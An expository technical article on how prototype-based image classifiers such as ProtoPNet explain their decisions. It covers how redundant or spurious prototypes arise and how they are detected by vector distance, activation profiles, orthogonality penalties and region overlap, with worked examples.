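# Detecting redundant or spurious concepts in prototype-based explanations of neural networks

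## How prototypes explain a decision, and how they go wrong

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label, such as the species of a bird. Most are now neural networks, which compute the label using millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell directly from those numbers why the network chose a label. In a prototype-based explanation, the network, or a separate method applied to it, identifies a stored example that the new picture resembles, called a prototype, and presents the resemblance as the reason for the label. A prototype usually comes from a training image, and often from only a part of one, such as a head or a wing.

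The best-known design is ProtoPNet (for "prototypical part network"), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. It is a part-prototype network, meaning it scores each class by how strongly parts of the image match learned prototypes of parts. Its main test was on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, where the prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the same network without them.

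Such an explanation helps only if the prototypes differ from one another and represent relevant features, and often they don't. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) presents one bird class for which six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes show nearly identical wing patterns. For the American goldfinch, it reports that five of the ten fall on the background. In the first case, the explanation appears to offer ten pieces of evidence, but the repeated wing patterns leave perhaps five distinct ones.

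### One photograph, two prototypes

ProtoPNet first passes the photograph, 224 by 224 pixels, through a convolutional network, the standard kind of network for images, which slides small learned filters over the picture. The output is a 7 by 7 grid of cells. Each cell holds a feature vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers (depending on the version) that describes roughly one patch of the photograph. The space containing these vectors is called the latent space. A prototype is a vector of the same length, so the network can measure its distance from the vector in every cell.

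Write d for the distance between a prototype and a cell. The network turns it into an activation, a number that says how strongly the prototype matches there:

activation = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small positive constant that keeps the fraction finite when d is zero. The activation is large when the cell lies close to the prototype and falls towards zero as the distance grows. The 49 activations form the activation map. The network keeps only the largest of them, multiplies it by a weight for each class, and adds up the results class by class. The softmax function then turns the class scores into probabilities.

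In a small worked example, the grid has only four cells, each vector has only two numbers, and ε is 0.0001. Prototype H, from a woodpecker's head, is (0.8, 0.2), and prototype W, from a sparrow's wing, is (0.4, 0.6).

| Cell | Feature vector | d² to H | Activation of H | d² to W | Activation of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| top right | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.34 | 1.37 |
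| bottom left | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.04 | 3.26 |
| bottom right | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.49 | 1.11 | 0.25 | 1.61 |

H matches best at the top left, with a similarity of 4.61, and W at the bottom left, with 3.26. Suppose each prototype has weight 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other, as it does early in training. The woodpecker then scores 4.61 − 0.5 × 3.26 = 2.98 and the sparrow scores 3.26 − 0.5 × 4.61 = 0.95. The softmax converts these scores to a probability of about 88% for the woodpecker.

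The activation is steep close to the prototype and nearly flat elsewhere. Cutting d² from 0.04 to 0.01 raises the activation by 1.35, while cutting it from 0.50 to 0.49 raises the activation by about 0.01. This matters when people compare prototypes by their activations.

Chen and colleagues print the whole sum for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. A head prototype with activation 6.499 and weight 1.180 contributes 7.669 points, and a wing prototype contributes 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 points. The total is 32.736 for the red-bellied woodpecker and 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker. The head's activation measures only how strongly the head was present, while its 7.669 points measure concept relevance, which is how much it contributed to this prediction.

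### How a prototype gets its picture

Training runs in three stages, which can repeat. In the first stage, the network adjusts its filters and prototypes together to lower a loss, which measures how badly it is doing. The loss has three terms. Cross-entropy penalises wrong labels. The cluster term takes the smallest squared distance between any cell of a training image and any prototype of the image's own class, then averages this over all training images. Lowering it tends to bring at least one cell of each image close to a prototype of the right class. The separation term is the same average computed with the prototypes of all other classes and given a minus sign, so lowering it pushes those prototypes away. During this stage, Chen and colleagues fix the last-layer weights at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class.

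At this point a prototype is a vector with no corresponding image. Projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from any training image of its class. Each prototype now corresponds to a cell of a real photograph, which the network can show. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move little and the winning class leads by enough. The last stage refits only the weights, with a penalty that pushes the cross-class weights towards zero. Without that penalty, the network could rely on reasoning such as "this is a woodpecker because it isn't a sparrow".

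For each prototype, the user sees the source patch it came from, its activation map on the new image, and its weight. To cut out the source patch, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 by 7 activation map to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of its values. In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) point out that this cropped picture is the only part of the explanation not guaranteed to be faithful; the rest is the calculation that produced the label.

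According to the survey *This looks like what?* (2025), people consider ProtoPNet interpretable because its final step is a linear sum that is easy to analyse, the sum uses only the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two properties, but the third depends on training, which can produce redundant or spurious prototypes.

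Prototypes can also come from a network that has no prototype layer. One way is to collect the image patches that most strongly activate a single internal unit. Chen and colleagues object that such prototypes take no part in the computation, so an explanation built on them may misdescribe the decision. Another method finds prototypes that each represent a whole way of reaching a prediction. It records how much each internal concept contributed to each prediction, groups the predictions with similar records, and picks a typical image for each group. One prototype for "ship" might then represent predictions based on masts, and another might represent those based on the water around the hull.

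### What counts as a repeat

A redundant prototype repeats another prototype's concept. "Repeats" has at least four senses, and two prototypes can be redundant in one sense but not another.

Two prototypes can be nearly the same vector. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, measure this by the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the prototypes of a class, and they find ProtoPNet's prototypes close together. If two vectors are identical, so are their activation maps and their scores on every image; only the weights can differ. But nearly identical prototypes can still have quite different activations. By the triangle inequality, the distances from two prototypes to any given cell differ by at most the distance between the prototypes, but the steep activation function can turn that small difference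 into a large one. For example, if two prototypes are 0.1 apart and an image contains the patch that one of them came from, then with ε at 0.0001 that prototype has activation 9.21 on the patch and the other has 4.61.

Two prototypes can also be redundant in their behaviour, meaning that they have the same activation profile, which is the list of a prototype's activations over a whole dataset. But a head prototype and a wing prototype of one species can have nearly the same profile, because both activate strongly on almost every photograph of the species and weakly on the rest. Their vectors still lie far apart, and a person would want to keep both. Their activations would differ on a photograph where a leaf hides the head, but whether the dataset contains enough such photographs is a matter of chance.

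Redundancy can also mean that prototypes match the same image region. *OPAL* (2026), which proposes another part-prototype classifier, scores this from 0, when all the prototypes of a class peak at different cells of the grid, to 1, when they all peak at the same cell. The score detects ten prototypes clustered on one wing, but it would miss two prototypes for plain sky if one peaked to the left of the bird and the other to the right. Lin and Wright make a related distinction between a part and a region. Two "wing" prototypes may cover the wing tip and the wing bar, and Lin and Wright treat them as redundant only to the extent that their activated pixels overlap.

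Two prototypes that highlight exactly the same region may still not be redundant, because they can respond to different features of it. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, show a ProtoPNet prototype from a white pelican that could represent the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape. If one prototype responded to the beak's colour and another to its outline, both could peak on the beak and activate similarly across ordinary pelican photographs. Changing a photograph's hue would lower the activation of only the colour prototype.

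Finally, two prototypes can mean the same thing to a person. Nauta and Seifert report that Sinhamahapatra and colleagues inspected ProtoPNet's prototypes by eye to see whether they were "semantically disentangled", and found many redundant ones. They also cite 2020 work by Nauta and colleagues as finding more than 200 prototypes that are identical or visually similar. The usual set-up on the bird photographs has 2,000. People can misjudge redundancy, however, because they and networks don't find the same things alike. One prototype that Nauta and colleagues examine comes from a spotted catbird, and a person might think it stands for something green. ProtoPNet matched it to a patch of a different colour because of the dotted texture. So a reviewer inspecting the prototypes could see two green speckled patches and call them redundant, although one responds to speckles and the other to green.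 It also seems possible for two prototypes to have distant vectors but show what a person would call a single concept, such as the same wing bar photographed in sun and in shade.

Which sense matters depends on what the comparison is for. Vectors and profiles can be enough for someone who wants a smaller network, but anyone who has to read the explanations needs to know what the prototypes mean, and no distance in the latent space measures that directly.

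### Spurious prototypes, and some that only look it

A spurious prototype represents a concept that occurs with a class in the training data but does not make something a member of that class. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia et al., 2022) illustrates this with the crested auklet, a seabird. Every training photograph of the auklet contains a blue square, and the network learns the square as an auklet prototype. It then misses auklets without the square and labels an albatross with a square as an auklet. Less artificial examples include text printed on chest X-rays and patches of sky, sea or foliage.

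The square is spurious because the bird is still an auklet without it. The activations can't show this, since the square predicts the label perfectly in the training data.

A prototype that responds to background need not be spurious in this sense. Chen and colleagues notice that when the training patches nearest to a prototype come from a mixture of classes, the prototype usually shows background, and they can prune such prototypes automatically. Sky that appears behind every species doesn't help identify any one of them, so it is more useless than misleading. Some background belongs in the decision. Snow, in an example from Bontempelli and colleagues, may be useful for a class such as "winter" and irrelevant for "dog" or "wolf", so the same concept can be sound for one class and spurious for another. Lin and Wright penalised their own network whenever too large a share of a prototype's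 activation fell on the background. They got their best accuracy, 82.02%, when they tolerated a share of about 20 to 25%, and a limit below 10% hurt performance. They explain that the edge of an object carries information, which sounds right, though it also means that part of this "background" is really the object's outline. A spurious concept can also be on the object itself, for example if one field station puts a coloured leg ring on every bird it photographs.

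An unclear prototype may represent either a sound concept or a spurious one. The pelican prototype may respond to a good feature of pelicans, but the patch alone doesn't show the user which one. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler example, a yellow square that might activate a prototype through its shape, its colour or both. Mixing concepts is a separate problem. Nauta and Seifert give the example of a single prototype that responds to both the sun and dogs, and both concepts may be proper reasons for the label.

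The *Unified Framework* paper helps to distinguish these faults. It requires a set of concepts to be sufficient to determine the label and roughly independent of each other, and each concept to be meaningful and easy to interpret. Separately, it requires concepts irrelevant to the task to have weights near zero. By these criteria, the blue square can be a faultless concept, clear and easy to name, and the error lies in the weight that connects it to "auklet". The independence condition must be read loosely to serve as a test for redundancy, because a species' head and wing appear together in nearly every photograph and so are far from statistically independent, even though neither repeats the other.

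### Why training produces repeats

No term in ProtoPNet's loss compares two prototypes of the same class. The cluster term takes a minimum, so a single prototype near some cell of an image satisfies it for that image, and the class's other nine prototypes can be anywhere, including the same spot. The separation term involves only the prototypes of other classes. Lin and Wright attribute the redundancy to the lack of an explicit mechanism for diversity in the standard objectives.

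If anything, cross-entropy favours repeated prototypes. While the weights stay at 1, a class's own prototypes add the sum of their activations to its score. Suppose that on a woodpecker the best head prototype reaches 4.6 and the best wing prototype 3.3, and that both stay equally low on other species. Two copies of the head prototype contribute 9.2, while one of each contributes 7.9, so the copies give a lower loss as long as the head is visible. Photographs with a hidden head favour having one of each, but a training set may contain few of them.

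Projection can then turn near-copies into exact copies. The bird dataset has about 30 training photographs per species, each with 49 cells, so each prototype is projected onto one of about 1,470 vectors. Two prototypes of the same class that are already close together may well be projected onto the same vector.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, propose a deeper cause. Late in training with cross-entropy, the feature vectors of a class cluster ever more tightly around their average, a pattern called neural collapse. If the feature vectors for every cell of every image in a class converge to one point, all the prototypes of that class must converge there too. Jia and colleagues conclude that a mild penalty on similar prototypes doesn't guarantee that they stay distinct, because the cross-entropy loss can outweigh it.

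Their argument describes a limit, and trained networks seem to stop short of it. The goldfinch prototypes that Lin and Wright counted were split between background and wing, which could not happen if all the cells had become one vector. The measurements by Schlinge and colleagues fit a partial collapse better, since ProtoPNet's prototypes lie close together within a class and show weak contrast in location. Their training set-up differed from the original one, which may have affected the results somewhat. Jia and colleagues' remedy also illustrates a difference among the four senses of redundancy. They force the prototypes of a class to be perpendicular to each other, which rules out coinciding vectors, but they add a separate penalty for overlapping activation maps because perpendicular vectors can still match the same region.

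Prototypes repeat across classes because ProtoPNet gives each class its own ten, so two species with the same wing bars need a separate wing-bar prototype each. The separation term counters this by pushing prototypes away from features that other classes share, but closely related species may have few unique features. In Chen and colleagues' diagram of the network, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow activates that species' head prototype at 3.954 and the Brewer's sparrow head prototype at 1.447. The network clearly distinguishes the two prototypes, but the small brown heads they show may look the same to a layperson.

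It is hard to say how much of the total is this sort of duplication, but later designs provide some evidence. ProtoPool, by Rymarczyk and colleagues, lets all classes share one pool of prototypes. In the comparison by Schlinge and colleagues, it used 205 prototypes on the bird dataset, where ProtoPNet used 2,000, and its accuracy was 67.3% against 70.2%. On a dataset of car models, it used 201 against 1,960 and did about equally well, at 83.3% against 82.6%. Most of ProtoPNet's prototypes therefore look unnecessary for the cars. The result for the birds is less clear, because ProtoPool's prototypes overlapped the background there more than those of any other network in the comparison. Some of the reduction may come from replacing several prototypes of a bird part, such as a wing, with a single prototype of background, such as sky.

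## Finding repeats by distance and by shared behaviour

The simplest way to search for repeats is to compare every pair of prototype vectors. This needs no images, and a computer can quickly check the nearly two million pairs among 2,000 prototypes.

There are two common measures. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, the same distance that ProtoPNet measures between a prototype and a cell. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the head prototype H, (0.8, 0.2), and the wing prototype W, (0.4, 0.6), from the earlier example:

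distance = √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57

cosine = (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) / (0.825 × 0.721) ≈ 0.74

Distance and cosine similarity can disagree because the cosine ignores vector length. A prototype at (0.4, 0.1) has a cosine of 1 with H but lies 0.41 away from it, so it and H match different cells in a network that scores by distance. Distance is therefore the better guide for ProtoPNet. In networks that scale all vectors to the same length, both measures rank the pairs in the same order.

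Neither number means much without a baseline. *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) uses networks in which every number in a feature vector lies between 0 and 1. Two long vectors of random numbers from that range have a cosine of about 0.75, so a cosine of 0.74 need not indicate a strong resemblance. Ranking the pairs and inspecting the closest ones is safer than choosing a cut-off in advance.

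### Why distance misses repeats across classes

Distance finds repeats fairly well within a class, because training doesn't push them apart. It works less well between classes, where training can separate prototypes of parts that look alike. Suppose Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow have similar eyes, and each species has an eye prototype. The Henslow's prototype then activates strongly on photographs of Lincoln's sparrow. Chen and colleagues point out that the loss penalises this twice, once through the separation term and once through the negative weight between a prototype and the other classes. The network can reduce both penalties by using any small difference between the two eyes to move their feature vectors apart. The two prototypes then end up far apart, even though the eyes look alike to a person.

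Rymarczyk and colleagues show such pairs from their own networks. In one pair, both prototypes represent a bright belly with greyish wings, and in another, both represent a car's fender. The vectors in each pair are far apart, although the pictures plainly show the same kind of thing in somewhat different colours.

The separation is incomplete. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), two of the three prototypes closest to a cropped head of a western grebe belonged to other classes. A search by distance would probably find repeats like these, but it can't show how many others it has missed.

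### Comparing what prototypes do

ProtoPShare is a method for merging repeated prototypes in a trained ProtoPNet. It compares their activation profiles instead of their vectors. Write g(x, p) for the largest activation of prototype p anywhere in image x. The similarity of two prototypes p and p′ is then

similarity(p, p′) = 1 / Σ (g(x, p) − g(x, p′))²

where the sum runs over all training images. Rymarczyk and colleagues call this a data-dependent similarity, because its value depends on the images as well as on the prototypes.

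Suppose there are only three images, and two prototypes have the profiles (3.0, 0.2, 2.5) and (2.8, 0.3, 2.6). The differences are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, their squares add up to 0.06, and the similarity is 1/0.06, or about 16.7. A third prototype, with the profile (0.4, 2.9, 0.3), activates most on the second image, where the first prototype activates least. The squared differences between the first and third profiles add up to 18.89, so their similarity is about 0.05.

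Two prototypes can have nearly the same profile while their vectors are far apart. A profile records only how well a prototype matches its best cell in each image, and the two prototypes may match different cells, so the measure can find the belly and fender pairs. It still depends on incomplete separation, though. If training had fully separated the sparrows' eyes, each eye prototype would activate only on its own species, and the profiles would differ as much as the vectors do.

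The sum in the formula grows with the number of images, so a similarity of 16.7 is meaningless on its own, and only the ranking of pairs matters. The formula also compares the sizes of activations, not just their pattern. A prototype that always activates half as strongly as another follows the same pattern, but the profiles (3.0, 0.2, 2.5) and (1.5, 0.1, 1.25) have a similarity of only 0.26. Two prototypes that hardly respond to anything can also look like the closest repeats. The profiles (0.3, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.2) have a similarity of 33, twice that of the well-matched pair above.

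Rymarczyk and colleagues plot the distances between all pairs of bird prototypes and find a peak of very close pairs when they compare behaviour, but not when they compare vectors. They suggest that the peak consists of prototypes with the same meaning but distant vectors. Some of it could also be pairs of rarely active prototypes, which behave alike because both are inactive on most photographs. A projected prototype always matches its own source photograph strongly, so no profile is flat over the whole training set, but a few strong matches among thousands of photographs may not be enough to keep such pairs out of the peak.

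### Merging the closest pairs

ProtoPShare starts with an ordinary trained ProtoPNet and ranks every pair of prototypes by similarity. It then selects enough of the most similar pairs to remove a fixed share of the prototypes (5, 10 or 15% in the experiments). It deletes one prototype from each pair, and the class that owned the deleted prototype uses the remaining one instead. The method adds the deleted prototype's weights to those of the remaining one, class by class. It then retrains the last layer for 25 iterations and repeats the process with the smaller set.

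Suppose the common yellowthroat and the prothonotary warbler each have a leg prototype that carries weight only for its own species, 1.1 for the yellowthroat and 1.2 for the prothonotary warbler. Merging them leaves a single leg prototype that keeps both weights. The explanation of a prothonotary warbler may now show a yellowthroat's leg, which is confusing unless the leg is the same in both species.

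When both prototypes belong to one species, the remaining prototype gets a weight of 2.3 for that species. If the two were exact copies, no scores change. The explanation is shorter and no longer presents one leg as two pieces of evidence, but the leg still counts twice in the species' score until retraining changes the weight.

Rymarczyk and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, merging prototypes across classes leaves a correct prediction unchanged. Each deleted prototype must lie close to its survivor, relative to its distance from the patch it matches best. For a rival class, the gap between the two prototypes can be at most about a fifth of that distance. Each class must also have a weight of 1 for its own prototypes and 0 for all others. Every merge can then lower the correct class's score, or raise a rival's, by at most

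log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the closeness condition is. Whatever δ is, this comes to no more than 0.82. If the correct class and its nearest rival have each had five prototypes replaced, and no other class has had more, a lead of 8.2 points is enough to keep the prediction safe.

The theorem applies only when the two vectors are close together, but ProtoPShare compares profiles to find repeats that a search by distance would miss because their vectors are far apart. Retraining also moves the weights away from 1 and 0. So the proof makes it plausible that merging near-copies is safe, but the evidence for the belly and fender pairs has to come from experiments.

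### What the merging experiments found

The table gives the accuracies that Rymarczyk and colleagues reported in 2020 for the photographs cropped to the bird. The third column is for a ProtoPNet trained with the smaller number of prototypes from the start. The fourth is for a model in which all classes shared that smaller number of prototypes throughout training.

| Convolutional network | Prototypes left | ProtoPNet trained at that size | Sharing from the start | ProtoPShare, merged from 2,000 |
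|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 400 | 72.59% | 68.33% | 74.72% |
| ResNet-152 | 1,000 | 71.51% | 69.38% | 73.61% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 46.21% | 37.64% | 74.72% |
| DenseNet-161 | 600 | 70.75% | 68.23% | 76.45% |

With ResNet-34, cutting 2,000 prototypes to 400 gave an accuracy about two points higher than training with 400 from the start. The gap for DenseNet-121 is much larger, but its ProtoPNet, at 46%, probably failed to train properly, so that row is weak evidence for merging. The 74.72% for ResNet-34 comes from retraining only the last layer. When Rymarczyk and colleagues also retrained the prototypes or the whole network, accuracy fell to 66% or lower.

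These comparisons hold the final number of prototypes fixed, so they don't measure how much accuracy merging loses relative to a full-sized ProtoPNet. Lin and Wright more recently compared ProtoPShare with ProtoPNet, using DenseNet-161 for both. ProtoPShare reached 74.40% accuracy and ProtoPNet 76.13%, but ProtoPShare did better on Coverage (0.594) and Diversity (0.184), two scores based on where prototypes activate in the image.

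Rymarczyk and colleagues also tried merging the pairs with the closest vectors and merging pairs at random. Merging by distance did about as well as merging by profile in the early steps, then lost accuracy faster. The early steps may mostly remove near-copies, which either measure can find. Random merging was worse than both, but it worked "surprisingly well" even with half of the prototypes gone. ProtoPNet's own pruning rule, which deletes prototypes that match a mixture of classes, fell between random merging and merging by distance. Accuracy dropped sharply at some point for every network, so they advise watching accuracy on held-out images during merging.

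The result for random merging shows that a network can still classify well after unlike prototypes are merged, since pairs picked at random will mostly show different things. Retraining the last layer seems to compensate for many bad merges, particularly while the network has more prototypes than it needs. High accuracy after a merge therefore shows that the network could do without one of the prototypes, but it doesn't show that the two represented the same concept.

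The evidence about meaning comes from looking at the prototypes. In one example, ProtoPShare merged eighteen prototypes from seventeen species into one, and according to Rymarczyk and colleagues all eighteen show a belly brighter than the wings. That feature is recognisable but broad, since a great many birds have it. The pattern of sharing also seems roughly what a birdwatcher would expect. Lincoln's sparrow shares three prototypes with the Savannah sparrow and none with the prairie warbler.

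A user study tested this more systematically. In it, 57 people each answered five questions about which of two pairs of prototypes had the more consistent meaning. One pair had very similar profiles and the other had very close vectors. Of the 285 answers, 195 favoured the pair with similar profiles, 61 favoured the pair with close vectors, and 29 were undecided. This is good evidence that people find the most similar pairs more consistent when ranked by profile than by vector distance. But the study used only four versions of the five-question questionnaire, so the answers cover about twenty comparisons. They also cover only the most similar pairs, and reducing a network from 2,000 prototypes to 400 requires merging pairs much further down the ranking.

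### Parts that always appear together

The main weakness of comparing profiles is that different parts that always appear together, like the head and wing described earlier, can look like repeats. In the made-up activations below, head A and head B are two prototypes of a woodpecker's head, so they are true repeats, and the third prototype is the same woodpecker's wing.

| Photograph | Head A | Head B | Wing |
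|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker 1 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Woodpecker 2 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Woodpecker 3 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Sparrow 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sparrow 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Woodpecker 4, head hidden by a leaf | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.3 |

Over the first five photographs, the similarity of head A and head B is 1/0.39, or about 2.6, and the similarity of head A and the wing is 1/0.08, or 12.5. An automatic search would therefore flag head A and the wing for a person to check as repeats before it flagged the two heads, and ProtoPShare would merge head A and the wing first. Adding the sixth photograph reverses the order. The similarity of the two heads falls only slightly, to 2.5, while that of head A and the wing falls to 0.07.

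A single photograph separates the two parts here because the formula squares the differences, so one large disagreement outweighs many small ones. Without such a photograph, adding any number of the usual kind won't separate them.

The same weakness can hide a spurious prototype. In the earlier example of the crested auklet and the blue square, a prototype for the square and one for the bird's beak would both activate on all the auklets and on little else, so their profiles could be almost identical. Merging them would keep only one, and their similarity gives no reason to choose the beak. If the merge kept the square, the network would lose a valid basis for its label and still rely on a spurious one, yet its accuracy on similar photographs might not change.

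It is hard to tell how often such merges happen in practice, but a later comparison in *OPAL* is worrying. It scores several part-prototype networks on consistency, which is whether a prototype keeps matching the same annotated body part across test photographs of its class. ProtoPNet scores 28.3 and ProtoPShare only 9.9. Merging without regard to location could well cause this, because a prototype that matches the head in one species may match some other part in a species that uses it after the merge. The scores don't prove that explanation, since a shared prototype also has to match more varied birds, which could lower its consistency too. But they fit poorly with Rymarczyk and colleagues' claim that their prototypes are more consistent than ProtoPNet's.

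### Preventing repeats with perpendicular vectors

Other methods try to prevent repeats during training. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) adds a loss term that keeps prototypes distinct, with a setting for the minimum distance allowed between them. A more common approach is to push the prototypes of a class towards being orthogonal, or perpendicular, so that their cosines are zero. The usual penalty is

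orthogonality loss = ‖PPᵀ − I‖²

where the rows of P are the prototypes of one class. PPᵀ is the table of all their dot products, and I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The loss squares every difference between the two tables and adds up the results. If H and W belonged to one class and had length 1, their cosine of 0.74 would appear twice in the table, and the loss would be 2 × 0.74², or about 1.1. Perpendicular vectors of length 1 would reduce it to zero.

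*Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021), in which each prototype consists of several movable parts, applies such a penalty to all the parts within a class. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) uses it to make ProtoPNet's prototypes more diverse. *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which looks for signs of epilepsy in recordings of brain activity, uses it to keep the prototypes of a class from becoming too similar to represent the class's full complexity.

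All three apply the penalty only within classes, so two species can still have the same wing-bar prototype. Extending it to every pair could not make all the prototypes perpendicular to each other, because a 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular vectors and ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes for the birds. In ProtoPool, the classes share one pool of prototypes, and each class has a number of slots to fill from it. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021), which introduced ProtoPool, adds an orthogonality penalty that stops a class from filling two slots with the same prototype, but two prototypes in the pool can still be alike.

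Training can make prototype vectors almost perpendicular to one another. In *Beyond Shortcut Learning*, Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a network to detect faked images of faces. The network divides each image into patches and describes each patch as a weighted mixture of 128 prototypes. It has two such sets of prototypes, at different depths. The training loss includes an orthogonality penalty on all 128 prototypes in a set, which can all be perpendicular because the space has more than 128 dimensions. After training, the average absolute cosine between different prototypes is 0.00019 in one set and 0.00047 in the other. Shuai and colleagues conclude that the prototypes have "minimal redundancy".

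The penalty seems useful, since adding it raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on each of four test sets. But the cosines are weak evidence for the conclusion about redundancy. The training loss directly pushes them towards zero, so their small size mainly shows that training succeeded in reducing them. Vectors can also be nearly perpendicular without representing anything. Feature vectors in this type of network normally have 1,024 entries, and two random vectors of that length, with positive and negative entries equally likely, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.025.

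Perpendicular prototypes, whose cosine similarity is zero, can have identical activation profiles. For example, a network might score matches by dot product and have the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1). If every wing patch has the feature vector (0.7, 0.7) and every sky patch has (0.1, 0.1), both prototypes score 0.7 on wings and 0.1 on sky.

*OPAL* provides experimental evidence that something like this happens in trained networks. Its five prototypes per class are perpendicular by construction, and an added step makes them compete for each location in the image. Without this step, the prototypes were still perpendicular, but those of a class mostly peaked in the same cells. On a scale where 100% means that all five share one cell, the average overlap ranged from 72.1% to 93.6% across five datasets. For the birds it was 77.3%, meaning that the five prototypes peaked in about two different cells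 on average. With the competition, the overlap was below 5% on every dataset. Prototypes that peak in one cell may still respond to different features of it, such as colour and shape, but perpendicular vectors don't guarantee separate pieces of evidence.

Shuai and colleagues' network also has a form of competition, because the weights of its 128 prototypes must add up to 1 for every patch. The prototypes may therefore be quite varied, and the better evidence for this is how the network uses them. Shuai and colleagues measured the effective rank of the weights on 4,000 images, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the weights vary and can be at most 127 here. It was about 95 in one set and 104 in the other. Most of the prototypes therefore seem to do something different from the rest, but the effective rank is well below the maximum even though the vectors are almost exactly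 perpendicular. Some of the shortfall may come from repetition, and some from prototypes whose weights vary less than others. The training loss also contains a term that pushes the effective rank up, so it isn't fully independent evidence either.

Shuai and colleagues allow that perpendicular prototypes may still be redundant. On faces made with FaceDancer, a face-swapping method absent from the training data, accuracy was 85.1% with 32 prototypes and 83.5% with 128. They suggest that the larger number may introduce "redundant directions". They also acknowledge that their prototypes may not correspond to recognisable traces of forgery, such as the edge where one face was blended into another. Because the prototypes are learned vectors with no source photographs, a reviewer who suspected a repeat could compare where two prototypes respond, but could not compare their source patches.

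## Finding repeats by where prototypes look

Prototypes for a woodpecker's head and wing can have nearly the same activation profile, but they match different parts of the photograph. Comparing the regions that two prototypes match therefore distinguishes pairs that would look like repeats from their profiles alone.

The usual procedure starts with the activation maps of both prototypes on one photograph. Because one map may have much larger values than the other, the procedure rescales each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A threshold then turns each map into a region, which contains every cell at or above the threshold. The overlap between the two regions is their intersection over union (IoU):

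IoU = cells in both regions / cells in at least one region

It is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions with no cell in common. In this made-up example, two prototypes respond to a row of five cells:

| Prototype | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The choice of threshold can make the same two maps look like exact repeats or unrelated prototypes. With a threshold of 0.5, A covers cells 1 and 2 and B covers cells 2 and 3, so the IoU is 1/3. With a threshold of 0.3, both cover cells 1 to 3 and the IoU is 1. With a threshold of 0.9, only the two peaks remain and the IoU is 0.

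Rescaling sets the highest cell of every map to 1, so even a prototype that matches nothing in the photograph produces a region. The comparison therefore makes sense only for prototypes that activate strongly on the photograph.

Jia and colleagues use no threshold in their penalty for overlapping maps. They apply the softmax function to each map to get weights that add up to 1, then take the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights. For the maps above, this gives 0.91. The number is hard to interpret because cells with almost no activation also count towards the similarity. Two five-cell maps with single peaks of 1 at opposite ends and zeros elsewhere would still get 0.74. The effect should be weaker in their network, where peaks can be higher and another penalty concentrates each map on a few cells.

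### Assigning prototypes to body parts

The IoU shows how much two regions overlap but not what they contain. Lin and Wright add this information with the part annotations of the bird dataset, which cover 15 parts, such as the beak. They represent each part by a mask, the set of pixels that belong to it, and compute

part overlap = pixels in both the prototype's region and the part / pixels in the part

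A prototype is assigned to a part if this value exceeds a threshold, 0.2 for the birds. Dividing by the size of the part keeps small parts from counting for too little. A prototype can belong to several parts or to none.

Their first score, Coverage, combines precision, the fraction of prototypes that belong to at least one part, with recall, the fraction of parts that have at least one prototype. It is the harmonic mean of the two:

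Coverage = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a network that puts every prototype on the wing gets a low score despite its perfect precision.

The second score measures repetition:

Diversity = 1 − (Redundancy + Imbalance) / 2

Lin and Wright compute Redundancy by averaging the IoU over all pairs of prototypes that belong to the same part, then averaging the results over the parts. Imbalance is the Gini coefficient of the number of prototypes on each part. It is 0 when all parts have the same number and close to 1 when one part has them all. Lin and Wright consider imbalance the more critical fault, although their formula gives redundancy and imbalance equal weight.

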